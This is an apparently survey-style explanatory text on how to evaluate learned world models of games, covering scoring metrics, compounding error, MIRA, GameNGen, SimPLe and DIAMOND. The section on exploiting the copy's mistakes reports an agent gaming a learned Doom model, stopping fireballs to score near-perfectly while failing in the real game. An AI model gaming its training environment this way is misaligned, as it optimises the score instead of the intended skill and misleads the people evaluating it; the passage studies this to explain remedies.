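If the game is random, a perfect copy will often disagree with the recording. For example, if enemies are equally likely to enter from either side, the copy matches the recorded side in only about half the tests.

Squared error makes this worse. Let X and X′ be two independent futures of the same game, and let μ be the average of all its possible futures. Then

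average of ‖X − X′‖² = 2 × average of ‖X − μ‖²

A perfect copy that generates one possible future has exactly twice the expected squared error of a blurred average of all possible futures, even though that average could never appear in the game. If the tester averages the squared errors before converting to decibels, the perfect copy scores 3 dB lower.

If the copy gives probabilities, the tester can score it by likelihood, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over many trials, the true probabilities have the lowest average penalty. When an enemy is equally likely to enter from the left or right, that minimum is ln 2, or about 0.693. A copy that gives the left side 60% averages about 0.714. A copy that always alternates sides gives zero probability to a repeat, so its penalty becomes infinite the first time an enemy enters from the same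 side twice in a row.

Likelihood also penalises small errors more heavily than MSE does, but background pixels still affect the score. If a copy assigns a probability of 0.999 to the right colour of every background pixel, the penalties for a full Atari screen add up to about 34. Assigning only a 1% probability to the right colour for each of the ball's eight pixels adds about 37. Slightly low probabilities across the background can therefore add about as much to the penalty as missing the ball. Likelihood is harder to apply to diffusion models such as DIAMOND, because they generate frames without directly computing the probability of each one.

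Khan and colleagues computed likelihood over attributes of Crafter's next state, such as a zombie's position, instead of over pixels. The models they tested were made of short programs that give probabilities for these attributes. The model had to rank the true next state against 6 to 10 others that break the game's rules, for example because a tool appears without the materials to make it. They also counted the edits needed to turn the model's predicted state into the recorded one.

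The two scores often disagreed. A model that guessed at random ranked the true state first in 8.5% of cases and needed about 122 edits. An earlier method, PoE-World, needed only about 11 edits but ranked the true state first in just 10.8% of cases. WorldCoder, which assumes that the game is deterministic, needed 27 edits and never ranked the true state first. Khan and colleagues' method did best on ranking, at 18.7%, and needed about 9 edits. Most of a Crafter state stays the same from one step to the next, so a model can get a low edit count by predicting no change, much as a frozen frame gets a high PSNR.

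A model can pass the ranking test with the wrong probabilities for legal outcomes, because all the alternatives are illegal. A copy that sends 60% of enemies from the left, when the original game sends 50%, could still rank an entry from either side above a teleporting enemy.

### Comparing sets of clips

A tester can also collect many clips from the original and many from the copy and compare the two sets. The usual measure is a Fréchet distance. A pretrained network turns each frame or clip into a list of features, and the tester computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set. The distance is

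‖μ_original − μ_copy‖² + Tr(Σ_original + Σ_copy − 2(Σ_original Σ_copy)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, uses features of single frames, and the Fréchet Video Distance, or FVD, uses features of short clips. Lower is better for both.

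No clip has to match a particular recording, so a faithful copy of a random game can score well. But the distance doesn't depend on which clip belongs to which starting point, so a copy that ignored the player's inputs and generated typical play could also score well. FID wouldn't detect the copy that alternates sides. FVD could, but only with clips long enough to contain two entries. Two finite sets of clips from the original will differ slightly, and the distance between them is a useful baseline for the copy.

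The tester can sometimes avoid the problem by removing the randomness. In Atari, for example, the tester can turn off sticky actions, or leave them on and give the copy the actions the emulator carried out instead of the ones the agent chose. If that isn't possible, the tester can run the original several times from the same state with different random seeds and compare the copy's prediction with the resulting futures, all of which are valid.

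### MIRA, a neural Rocket League

*MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these measures to a single system, a learned emulator of two-against-two Rocket League also called MIRA. The emulator has 5 billion weights and generates all four players' views at 20 frames a second. It learned from 10,000 hours of matches between copies of a bot called Nexto. A codec compresses the video into small arrays of numbers, called latents, and turns latents back into pictures. MIRA itself predicts the next latent from the last two seconds of play and the players' key presses.

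Hu and colleagues use PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS only to test the codec, arguing that nobody can know the exact future of a match. This argument is weaker for their full model, which receives all four players' actions, because they describe the game as nearly deterministic once those actions are known. It holds better for the smaller model used in many of their experiments, which receives only one player's keys and has to predict what the other three cars will do.

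Their game-state probe does compare rollouts with the recorded match. The probe is a small network that reads 50 numbers from MIRA's internal activity: the position, orientation and velocity of the ball and each car. Hu and colleagues trained it while MIRA processed real play, and then applied it to MIRA's rollouts under the recorded actions. They compared its readings with the game's own physics data, and report that the positions of the ball and cars in rollouts track the true ones. (What a probe of internal activity proves is a separate question, since the information may be present without affecting the picture.)

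With a simpler, linear probe, the error in the ball's position fell from 2,130 units for the model with 100 million weights to 1,448 for the one with 5 billion. A unit is one centimetre, so the best result was still off by more than 14 metres, on a field about 82 metres wide and 102 metres long between the walls.

### Recovering the controls from the video

To test whether rollouts follow the players' inputs, Hu and colleagues trained an action probe to detect from 0.4 seconds of video which of nine keys the player pressed. They evaluated it by average precision (AP), which is high when the probe gives its highest scores to the moments when the player pressed the key. On real video, its AP averaged 0.84 over the nine keys.

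The action recoverability ratio, or ARR, for action a is

ARR(a) = AP_gen(a) / AP_recon(a)

AP_gen comes from the rollout, and AP_recon comes from the real clip after the codec has compressed and redrawn it. Hu and colleagues divide AP_gen by AP_recon and average the ratio over the nine keys. A value of 1 means the key presses are as easy to recover from the rollout as from the redrawn clip. Dividing by AP_recon helps correct for the probe's mistakes and for the codec's effect on the picture. *ForgeWM* (2026) avoids a similar evaluator, trained on real frames, because its scores can reflect how closely a video resembles real footage rather than how well it follows the controls. The division doesn't remove this problem entirely, since a rollout can look worse than a redrawn clip even when the cars respond correctly to every key press.

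A model that didn't respond to the controls would still score well above zero. The probe could only guess which keys were pressed, so its AP for each key would be about equal to the share of windows in which the player pressed that key. For "forward", that share is 83% and the probe's AP on real video is 0.965, so the ratio would be about 0.86. The same calculation over all nine keys gives an average of about 0.44. A single-player version of MIRA scored 0.91. Two models that predicted pixels directly instead of latents scored 0.61 and 0.49, the second only slightly above the 0.44 expected from guessing.

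A copy might also score well by imitating the bot instead of responding to the keys, since the bot chose the recorded keys. MIRA can do this to some extent. Hu and colleagues hid some players' keys during training, and cars without commands now keep playing plausibly. Their study with human raters better tests whether MIRA responds to the keys, because it applied the actions from one clip to the opening frame of another. Raters then judged how faithfully the result followed those actions.

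ARR correlated strongly with the raters' scores. Across the models that had both, the correlation was 0.84 between the scores and 0.93 between the rankings. The comparison included the pixel models, which are much worse than the rest, and such a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

### Sharper pictures and worse rollouts

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a codec that redraws real video more accurately leads to better rollouts. They trained a single-player model on each of several codecs and measured FID and FVD four seconds into the rollouts:

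| Codec | PSNR of redrawn video | LPIPS of redrawn video | FID of rollouts | FVD of rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a pretrained image network | 29.7 | 0.051 | 10.7 | 163.1 |
| Same design, trained from scratch | 32.2 | 0.068 | 22.5 | 375.0 |
| Trained from scratch to imitate the pretrained network | 31.4 | 0.056 | 15.7 | 271.5 |
| Pretrained, without perceptual measures in training | 30.3 | 0.104 | 26.8 | 194.1 |
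| Pretrained, with less compression | 31.9 | 0.029 | 11.8 | 214.3 |

All four alternatives had a higher PSNR than the first codec but produced worse rollouts. Three of them also had worse LPIPS scores, which would have been a warning sign. The fourth, which compressed less, was better than the first codec on all seven measures of redrawn video but worse on all three measures of rollouts. A codec only has to redraw a given picture, whereas the world model has to predict the next latent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network gives similar latents to similar situations, so a slightly wrong prediction still corresponds to a valid scene.

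FID and ARR also did not always improve together. When Hu and colleagues increased the amount of training data but kept the number of training steps fixed, FID stopped improving beyond about 50 hours of play, while ARR kept rising. Within a single training run, the pictures became realistic long before the model finished learning to follow the controls. Keys that were rare in the recordings had the lowest ARR. Of the two pixel models, the one with the better FID and FVD had the worse ARR, so someone choosing between them by picture quality would have picked the less responsive one.

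### Five minutes of stable pictures

MIRA trained on clips of four seconds, but Hu and colleagues ran rollouts for five minutes and tracked FID throughout. With the pretrained codec, FID stayed low and nearly flat. It rose 1.7 times as much with the codec trained from scratch, and 1.3 times as much with the one trained to imitate the pretrained network. The training method mattered more. A model that had only ever predicted from clean, real frames ended up with an FID about ten times higher than one trained with noise added to the frames. (How errors build up over a rollout is the subject of the next section.)

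A flat FID means the frames still look like Rocket League, but the match can contain errors that FID doesn't detect. In one five-second stretch, MIRA's match clock read 4:54, 4:53, 4:53, 4:54 and 4:53, though each reading would look normal in a single frame. The replay after a goal never shows the goal that was just scored. A ball that nobody touches tends to start rolling towards a goal, probably because the ball was rarely still in the bots' matches.

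The bots also played very differently from people. They pressed about 390 keys a minute, while people were slower and much less regular. Hu and colleagues found that MIRA remained stable and responsive when people played it, but in about 40 minutes of human play, they counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that the player had not commanded. This was clearest at kickoff, when the bots almost always boost towards the ball. MIRA's car sometimes did so even when the player held back.

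## How errors grow with the length of the prediction

In a rollout, each predicted screen becomes input for the next prediction, so an error at one step can cause more errors later. Researchers call this compounding error. How quickly it ruins a rollout depends on whether the game amplifies or shrinks small differences and on the kind of mistake the copy makes.

### Small errors of position

Suppose that in any situation, the copy's next position for the ball is within e pixels of the original's. Suppose also that two balls d pixels apart in the original are at most L × d pixels apart one step later, if the player does the same thing in both cases. If a rollout is already off by dₖ pixels after k steps, the game's rules can stretch that error to L × dₖ, and the copy can add a new error of up to e:

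dₖ₊₁ ≤ L × dₖ + e

Starting from d₀ = 0 and applying this k times gives

dₖ ≤ e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, give this proof for any deterministic environment. With an error of 0.1 pixels a step over 50 steps, a little over three seconds of Atari play, the result depends almost entirely on L:

| L | What happens to an old error | Largest possible error after 50 steps |
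|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Shrinks by 10% a step | About 1 pixel |
| 1 | Stays the same | 5 pixels |
| 1.1 | Grows by up to 10% a step | About 116 pixels |

An Atari screen is only 160 pixels wide. When L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 1 pixel, however long the rollout. When L is 1, halving e doubles the number of steps before the error reaches a given size. When L is 1.1, halving e adds only about seven steps, because earlier errors can double over those steps.

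Errors can persist, shrink or grow at different moments in the same game. In Pong, an error in the ball's position stays the same while the ball is in free flight. An error in the paddle's position disappears when the paddle is pushed to the end of its range, since it stops in the same place either way. A bounce can magnify an error, because the ball's new angle depends on where it met the paddle. Li and colleagues expect L to exceed 1 in most control tasks with a lot of physical contact. The formula gives the worst case, which is 5 pixels after 50 steps if L is 1 and each step adds an error of 0.1 pixels. If those errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they typically add up to about 0.7 pixels.

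*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves the same formula with L taken from the learned model instead of the original. The proof uses the model's one-step error only in situations that the real environment reaches, so a tester can measure it from recordings. But L now describes how the copy responds to its own slightly wrong screens, which no recording contains. In Li and colleagues' version, L comes from the game, but the one-step error has to be small on those wrong screens. Either way, the tester needs to know how the copy behaves on inputs that it produced itself, and Bohan's first Pokémon copy failed on such inputs.

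### Wrong events

The formula is of little use when a tiny difference changes what happens next. For example, a ball that just touches the end of the paddle bounces back, but if it were one pixel further out, the player would lose a point. For events like these, counting mistakes makes more sense than measuring distances.

Suppose the copy has a 1% chance of producing a wrong event at each step, provided that nothing has gone wrong so far. The share of 100-step rollouts with no wrong event is then

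0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the copy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, half the rollouts have gone wrong by step 69. After a minute of play, or 900 steps, only about one in 8,500 is still correct. For 99% of 100-step rollouts to be correct, the copy could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

The mistakes can be concentrated in particular events. If the ball meets a paddle every 20 steps and the copy gets one contact in five wrong, the average error rate is still 1% a step, and about 33% of rollouts get through five contacts without a mistake. A tester who samples frames at random would find 99% of them correct and might never look closely at a contact.

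Once a model gets an event wrong, accurate predictions afterward rarely correct it. *StatePlay* shows two examples from ReactiveGWM, a fighting-game model that doesn't explicitly track health and other variables. In one, the opponent has no health left but stays standing and keeps attacking. In the other, the player should have lost but celebrates a win. Every later frame could follow perfectly from that celebration, and the match would still have the wrong result.

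### Adding up one-step distances

A third calculation covers both kinds of error, because it uses total variation, the measure of how well an ideal observer could tell two systems apart. For any player,

TV(k-step records) ≤ Σᵢ E[TV(original's observation i, copy's observation i)]

where the sum runs over steps 1 to k. Each term compares the two systems' probabilities for the next observation after the same history and action. E is the average over the histories that arise when this player plays the original. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) uses this kind of chain bound to analyse agents that train inside a learned model.

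The bound follows from considering a player who starts on the original and is switched to the copy after step i. Moving the switch one step earlier changes only which system produces observation i. The copy handles everything afterwards in both cases, which by the data-processing inequality cannot make the two sets of records easier to tell apart. The records therefore differ by at most the average one-step distance at step i. Moving the switch from step k back to the start, one step at a time, replaces the whole original with the copy, and the total change is at most the sum of the changes at each step.

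The bound is often loose. If the copy has a 1% chance at each step of producing an event that could never happen in the original, the bound after 100 steps is 1. Total variation never exceeds 1, so this bound rules out nothing. The actual distance is about 0.63. For the bound to guarantee a distance of at most 0.05 over 100 steps, the one-step distance would have to average at most 0.0005.

### Why test more than one step?

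If every term in the sum is zero, the copy's rollouts are perfect, so a tester who could measure the one-step distances on all the relevant histories would not need rollouts. In practice, the tester usually has only an average pixel error from recorded play, which can be low even when the chain bound guarantees nothing.

Suppose a copy draws every pixel one brightness step too dark on a scale of 0 to 255. Its PSNR is 48 dB, an excellent score. But the original never produces that screen, so the total variation distance is 1, as it would be for a slightly blurred frame. The sum then grows by 1 at every step, and the copy has to predict each next screen from one that never occurs in the original game.

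A coarser channel that hides the blur from the observer doesn't solve this, because the copy still takes the blurred frame as input and may respond to it differently than to a sharp one. Two histories that look the same to the observer can then lead the copy to different predictions, so the handover argument no longer works.

The recordings also cover only some players. The guarantee that *When to Trust Your Model* proves for a new policy therefore includes a penalty that grows as the policy's choices differ more from those of the policy that collected the data. If the recorded Pong player always returned the ball, a copy could get a perfect score in a one-step test on those recordings without having learned what happens after a miss.

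One response is to keep rollouts short and start them from real situations. *When to Trust Your Model* tried this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to be useful but trained the robot less well, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. When the model was given the same 450 actions 1,000 times, its predictions spread further and further apart and the rhythm of the hops faded.

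### Measured error curves

Li and colleagues tested directly whether low one-step error leads to low error later. They trained the same type of network to predict the state of a simulated walking humanoid, once on sequences of up to 3 steps and once on sequences of up to 100. The table gives the mean squared error in scaled units:

| Steps ahead | Trained on up to 3 steps | Trained on up to 100 steps |
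|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.345 |
| 16 | 0.432 | 0.258 |
| 100 | 0.776 | 0.300 |
| 200 | 0.888 | 0.348 |

A tester who looked only one step ahead would have chosen the network that was much worse from step 16 onwards.

Li and colleagues' own model predicts the final observation in one pass from the starting observation and the whole sequence of actions. Because it doesn't feed predictions back in, errors don't compound, but longer jumps may be harder to learn. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found such a trade-off in recordings of robots. Predicting step by step was more accurate up to one second ahead, while a single jump was more accurate from 1.5 seconds.

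The direct model also followed a game of Pong for 70 steps from a single screen, even though one screen doesn't show the ball's direction. A likely explanation is that the recorded player was a simple program that moved its paddle to follow the ball, so its actions revealed where the ball was. The model might do much worse with a player who moved the paddle for other reasons.

*SmallWorlds* plotted prediction error against how far ahead the model predicted, for four designs on three tasks. MoSim, which computes each state only from the previous one, started with relatively low error, but its error grew exponentially. Error grew less for the recurrent network, the transformer and the diffusion model. On a spinning top, the error fell, probably because the top eventually comes to rest, which makes later states easier to predict.

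On Pong, MoSim's error over 90 steps was about eight times the diffusion model's. *SmallWorlds* suggests that MoSim suits smooth physical change better than the abrupt changes in Atari games.

A flat curve can mean that the predictions no longer follow the real game. *SmallWorlds* suggests that the three flatter models gradually lose information about the particular rollout and rely instead on general patterns in the environment. Once a predicted game is unrelated to the real one, its error reaches a ceiling because it has no accuracy left to lose. A tester can find this ceiling by comparing the recording with unrelated recordings of the same game. If the curve levels off well below it, the copy is still tracking the real game.

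### Staying plausible and staying true

A rollout can look like something that could happen in the game without being accurate. To be accurate, it must show what the original game would have done from the same start with the same actions. If the game is random, the model must instead give each possible outcome the right probability.

A copy trained on its own predictions can learn to correct errors that make a screen look abnormal, for example by redrawing a blurred ball sharply, so these errors can shrink. Errors that lead to another normal-looking screen persist or grow. If the ball is sharp but five pixels too high in every frame the copy uses as input, those frames contain no sign of the mistake. MIRA's pictures stayed realistic for five minutes even though its match clock sometimes ran backwards.

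*FANE* (2026) presents a neural game engine that keeps a record of the game's state and draws the screen from it. The paper measures separately how well the screen matches that record and how well the engine matches the original game. In two tests, the counters on the screen agreed with the record about 97% and 98% of the time. But the engine's player had drifted an average of 299 and 393 map units from where the player would have been in the original game.

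Huang, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Nano World Models*, found a milder version in Counter-Strike. They gave a diffusion model four real frames and had it generate the next 46. The scene layout and camera movement held up, but weapons and textures drifted, and the perceptual distance from the real frames rose steadily. More denoising steps per frame reduced the distance throughout the rollout but did not stop it from growing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* similarly concludes that the known remedies for compounding error help, but that none eliminates it.

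In *DashVMC*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) modelled Geometry Dash, a game in which the player jumps over obstacles as a level scrolls past. The PSNR of their model's rollouts was nearly the same at 45, 100 and 200 steps, but beyond one screen of travel the rollouts no longer reliably predicted what would happen in the real level. Obstacles further ahead are not in the model's input, so it has to invent them unless it has memorised the level.

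Tariolle and Yger therefore limited their agents' practice in the model to 45 steps at a time. In all 15 comparisons, the agents survived longer on average in the real game after this practice than before it. A model that stays accurate for only a few seconds can still be good enough for training, as long as it isn't relied on for longer than that.

### Low one-step error and poor planning

LeWorldModel is a small world model that, like MuZero, predicts an internal state instead of a screen. A planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and chooses the one whose predicted final state is closest to the goal. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced the system on TwoRoom, in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door, and compared three trained versions. The one-step error is relative to assuming that nothing moves:

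| Version | One-step error | Reached goals 25 frames away | Reached goals 100 frames away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| The original developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

The planner had 50 steps to reach the nearer goals and 150 for the distant ones. Versions with lower one-step error succeeded more often on the nearer goals, but the two more accurate versions did far worse on the distant ones. When the planner had only 50 steps for the distant goals, both finished further from the goal on average than a player choosing actions at random.

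Singh trained each of the two new versions only once, and each success rate comes from only 50 attempts. The early version also received one frame of context, while the other two received three, so context length could explain the reversal just as well as accuracy.

Singh's follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), found that the corrected version's planning failures came mainly from how the planner measured closeness to the goal, not from compounding error. The distance between internal states stopped increasing once the dot was about 80 units from the goal and decreased beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal could count as progress. Prediction error rose slowly, from 0.066 of the nothing-moves baseline after 5 steps to 0.189 after 75, and the planner looked only 25 steps ahead.

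Singh then replaced this measure with a learned estimate of how many steps away the goal was, without retraining the model. Success on the distant goals rose from 26% to 98%. With the original developers' version, success was only 34% using the learned estimate, but 70% using a simpler measure based on the dot's position. Singh did not report the early version's results with either new measure, so it is still unclear how all three would rank with a better planner.

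Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, ran a larger study of LeWorldModel, with three training runs in each of three environments. In PushT, where the agent pushes a block into place, the first round of extra training cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. Across the 15 saved models from that round onwards, the error kept falling but had almost no correlation with planning success (−0.01). In TwoRoom, extra training cut the one-step error by 93% with no detectable gain in planning.

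Small differences in planning success are hard to measure this way. In the third environment, one unchanged model's success rate ranged from 58% to 84% depending only on the random seed used for planning. Cheung and He also measured only one-step error, so they cannot distinguish compounding error from a fault in the planner. They suggest repeating the measurement on full rollouts.

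## Letting people and agents play inside the copy

In a test that uses recorded actions, the player chose those actions while watching the original game. In closed-loop play, a person or an agent chooses each action while watching the copy. Suppose a copy of Pong draws the ball five pixels too high. The recorded actions move the paddle to where the ball was in the original, so it may miss the ball in the copy, whereas a live player moves the paddle to the ball on the screen and hits it. Some errors that spoil a recorded test therefore do little harm in live play, but others do more harm there. If the copy ignores the "left" key, the recorded actions include a few presses of it and then continue regardless, but a live player who needs to go left can't and loses the point.

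Nobody can test every sequence of actions, but a live player tries some that no recording contains, partly because of the copy's own mistakes. In principle, testing every fixed sequence would be enough. If the original and the copy agree on all of them, they also agree for every player who reacts to the screen, because the probability of any record of play is the player's probability of choosing those actions multiplied by the game's probability of giving those observations.

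The drawback is that there are no real frames to compare with. A tester can replay the player's actions in the original afterwards, but once the two screens differ, the player might have acted differently in the original. Closed-loop tests therefore usually measure something else, such as the player's score or how well an agent trained in the copy plays the real game.

### An agent that sees only predictions

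Oh and colleagues tested their networks this way as well as by pixel error. Their player was an agent of the kind Mnih and colleagues had developed, already trained on real frames. It chose 5% of its actions at random and based the rest on the last four frames, which all came from the prediction network during the test. After every n steps, the researchers restarted the network from the latest real frames. They tried values of n from 1 to 100. The real game had to run alongside with the same actions to supply those frames, so the agent was in effect playing the real game while seeing only predicted frames. Each average score came from 30 plays.

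With a restart every few steps, the agent scored almost as well as it did with real frames. With a restart only every 100 steps, it still scored much better than random play in three of the five games. The predictions it acted on in that setting were about 50 steps from the last real frame on average, and never more than 100, so the test doesn't cover longer rollouts.

The test separated the networks far more clearly than squared error did. The network without action input had nearly matched the full networks' error in most games, but the agent scored much worse with it when restarts were rare. Oh and colleagues think the full networks did better because they predicted the movement of the agent's own character. Without action input, the character on the screen doesn't respond properly when the agent presses "left", so the agent chooses its next action from the wrong position, and an error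 of a few pixels can affect every later decision.

They also used one-step predictions to help a learning agent explore. Such agents usually explore by occasionally taking a random action. Theirs instead used the network to predict the frame each action would produce, then took the action whose frame was least like those it had seen recently. In Q\*bert, this raised the agent's score from 3,876 to 8,238. When the real game's emulator supplied the look-ahead frames, the score was 7,969, and in all five games the two versions' scores were within about 7% of each other. The network was about as useful as the real game for this purpose, even though its longer predictions were badly wrong in some of the same games.

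### People at the controls

Chiappa and colleagues had people play their copies of Breakout, Freeway and Pong. They picked games with simple controls because they didn't expect a copy to handle long patterns of action missing from its training data, such as walking the player up and down the alley in Bowling. In one 500-step game of Pong, about half a minute of play, the opponent scored five times and the person twice. The copy updated the score correctly and moved the ball and paddles accurately. A 350-step game of Breakout also went well.

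Human play also changed which copies looked best. Copies trained only on their own predictions had the lowest long-term error on recordings, but they broke down more easily than copies from mixed training when a person reached a situation the recordings had not covered.

A person can also test a copy deliberately. In a copy of a three-dimensional maze, players walked into walls to see whether they stayed in place, and turned in a full circle to see whether the same walls came back. The copy passed both checks, although the far ends of long corridors were inconsistent. One player walked straight through a painting on a wall, probably because paintings were rare in the recordings. A copy of a car-racing game also remained playable for several hundred frames and responded sensibly when the car hit the wall on the right of the track. These sessions can reveal kinds of errors, but without a count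 of players and failures they don't show how common the errors are.

### GameNGen's version of Doom

GameNGen, built by Valevski and colleagues, is a neural copy of Doom that people can play at 20 frames a second. It adapts Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to predict the next frame from the last 64 frames and actions. The team trained it on 70 million examples from games an agent played as it improved, starting with its first random moves. They added noise to the past frames during training so that the network would learn to correct faulty input. Without this noise, the picture deteriorated after 20 to 30 frames even when the player stood still.

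The researchers showed ten raters short clips of the real game and the copy side by side and asked which was real. Across 130 clips, the raters were right 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% of the time with 3.2-second clips. In 150 more comparisons, using three-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play, they were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

These results are good evidence that short stretches of GameNGen look like Doom, but much weaker evidence that the two games are the same. If each of the 150 comparisons received one judgment, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the raters' true accuracy could be as high as 58%.

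The larger limitation is that the raters only watched, as did the people who judged MIRA's clips. They couldn't fire at an empty wall, or leave a room and come back to see whether it had changed. They also never saw more than 3.2 seconds at a time. A clip from the tenth minute can look perfect even if the level has changed since the first minute, because the rater has no earlier view to compare. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the copy's weaknesses, could often identify the real game after a few seconds of play.

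One of those weaknesses is memory. At 20 frames a second, 64 frames cover only 3.2 seconds. GameNGen can still maintain the player's health, ammunition and weapons for minutes, because they are on the screen and it copies them from frame to frame. It can infer the player's location from the view. It can also infer from the health and ammunition counts whether the player has already killed the enemies in an area, but this inference is sometimes wrong.

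For example, if the player keeps shooting at nothing, GameNGen may create an enemy. In the recordings, an enemy was usually present when the agent fired, so a shot was good evidence of an enemy. A network trained to predict those recordings benefits from using this evidence, although shooting doesn't make enemies appear in the real game. A test that replayed the agent's own actions would rarely reveal the mistake, because they include few shots at nothing. A person can reveal it by firing into an empty corridor.

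Picture accuracy also barely reflects the memory problem. Valevski and colleagues trained versions with different amounts of memory, and going from 4 frames to 64 raised the PSNR only from 22.26 to 22.36 dB. Most frames can be predicted well from the last few, so the rare ones that depend on something older hardly affect the average. Yet they report that it is easy to create situations in which three seconds of memory are not enough.

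Players can also go to places that the recordings barely cover. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a second copy on random play and tested both copies on recordings of people. The table gives the PSNR three seconds into a rollout, by how far the player was from the start of the level:

| Distance from the start | Trained on the agent's play | Trained on random play |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 20.9 dB | 20.2 dB |
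| Medium | 20.2 dB | 16.5 dB |
| Far | 17.5 dB | 15.4 dB |

Random play rarely gets far from the start, so it provides few examples of the middle of a level. The agent got further but left some areas unexplored, and GameNGen makes mistakes in those areas.

### Practising in the copy, playing in the original

Researchers can test whether practice in the copy is useful, rather than whether a player notices a difference. They train an agent in the copy and then measure its score in the original, called the transfer score. In most systems, the agent plays the real game for a while, the network trains on all the recordings so far, the agent practises in the updated copy, and the cycle repeats.

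SimPLe, from Kaiser and colleagues, went through this cycle 15 times. It used 102,400 steps of real play and 15.2 million steps in the copy, about 150 for each real one. To limit compounding error, it restarted the copy from a randomly chosen real situation every 50 steps. In Seaquest, agents did much worse without the random starts and with the copy running for 1,000 steps at a time.

Atari games have very different scoring systems, so researchers usually convert each score to a human-normalised score before averaging. *JEDI* gives the standard formula:

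(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

On the human-normalized scale, a random player gets 0 and the reference human gets 1. In Pong, a random player averages −20.7 points and the human averages 14.6. DIAMOND's agent averaged 20.4, so its normalized score is (20.4 + 20.7)/(14.6 + 20.7) = 41.1/35.3, or about 1.16.

Alonso and colleagues report mean scores of 0.33 for SimPLe and 1.46 for DIAMOND on the standard set of 26 Atari games, with about two hours of real play for each game. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) lists 1.65 for Simulus and 1.62 for its own method, ITC. Researchers have also trained agents inside learned environments beyond Atari. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, cite Dreamer 4 as a recent example.

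An agent can have a mean above 1 without beating the human in most games. DIAMOND's agents beat the human in 11 of the 26, and the average over the middle half of their results was only 0.64. Their score of 132.5 in Breakout, where the human got 30.5, counts as 4.54 and raises the mean. In Private Eye, they scored 114 and the human scored almost 70,000.

A high transfer score is evidence that the copy was adequate for training that agent at that task, but not that it is equivalent to the original game, because the score depends only on the strategy the agent ends up with. An agent could become an excellent Pong player by training in a copy that draws the wrong digits on the scoreboard. SimPLe's copy of Kung Fu Master produced the wrong number of opponents, but the agent trained with it averaged about 14,900 points in the real game, compared with about 600 for a random player. Kaiser and colleagues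 call such errors benign. An equivalent copy would have to predict the results of every sequence of actions correctly, including foolish ones that a trained agent never tries.

A low transfer score doesn't prove that the copy was bad, either, because the agent may have learned poorly. In one of SimPLe's runs of Freeway, the agent moved its chicken to the second lane and waited for a car to hit it, while other runs reached the maximum score. The researchers suspect that in the bad runs the agent stopped exploring too early, which left the copy with too few examples to learn from. A tester could separate the two causes by training the same kind of agent directly in the original.

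### Exploiting the copy's mistakes

A trained agent looks for whatever raises its score, and in a copy that can mean exploiting errors. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a clear case in a Doom level where monsters across the room throw fireballs and the player's score is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100.

In early experiments, the agent they trained inside their copy of this level found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, stopped the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The network had learned only from recordings of random play, which contained little evidence of what should happen when a player moved in such an unusual way.

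The agent also had an advantage that no player of the original has, because its input included the network's internal memory as well as the current compressed frame. When the agent plays the real game, this memory only summarizes what it has seen, but inside the copy the same memory determines what happens next. The agent could therefore learn how its movements changed the copy's hidden state.

The remedy was to make the copy more random. The network predicts probabilities for what comes next, and a setting called the temperature, τ, changes these before the copy picks an outcome. In the usual form, an outcome with probability p gets the weight p^(1/τ), and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a monster a 10% chance of firing. At τ = 1, the chance stays at 10%. At τ = 1.15 it rises to about 13%, and at τ = 0.1 it is practically zero. Ha and Schmidhuber trained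 agents at several temperatures and compared their average survival in the copy and in the real game:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the copy | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the copy never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent got a nearly perfect score there without learning to dodge. In the original game, it then did slightly worse than a random player, which survives about 210 steps.

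Higher temperatures made the tricks less reliable, because a monster might fire anyway. The agent had to learn to avoid fireballs, and this skill carried over to the original game. But too much randomness made the copy so difficult that the agent learned less. The score in the copy only falls as the temperature rises, so finding the best temperature requires trials in the original game.

The best agent came from a copy that was deliberately inaccurate. At τ = 1, the copy uses the probabilities the network learned from the recordings, which are its best estimate of how Doom behaves. At τ = 1.15, the copy distorts them, so that fireballs move more erratically and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. The distortion improved the transfer score by more than 200 steps.

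### A new agent in a finished copy

SimPLe and DIAMOND also guard against exploitation by repeatedly returning to the real game. If the agent finds a trick that works only in the copy, it tries the trick in the next round of real play and fails. That failure is added to the training data, which can improve the copy. So the final agent has practised in a series of copies, each corrected where that agent was going wrong. Its score doesn't establish that the last copy would be good for training a different agent.

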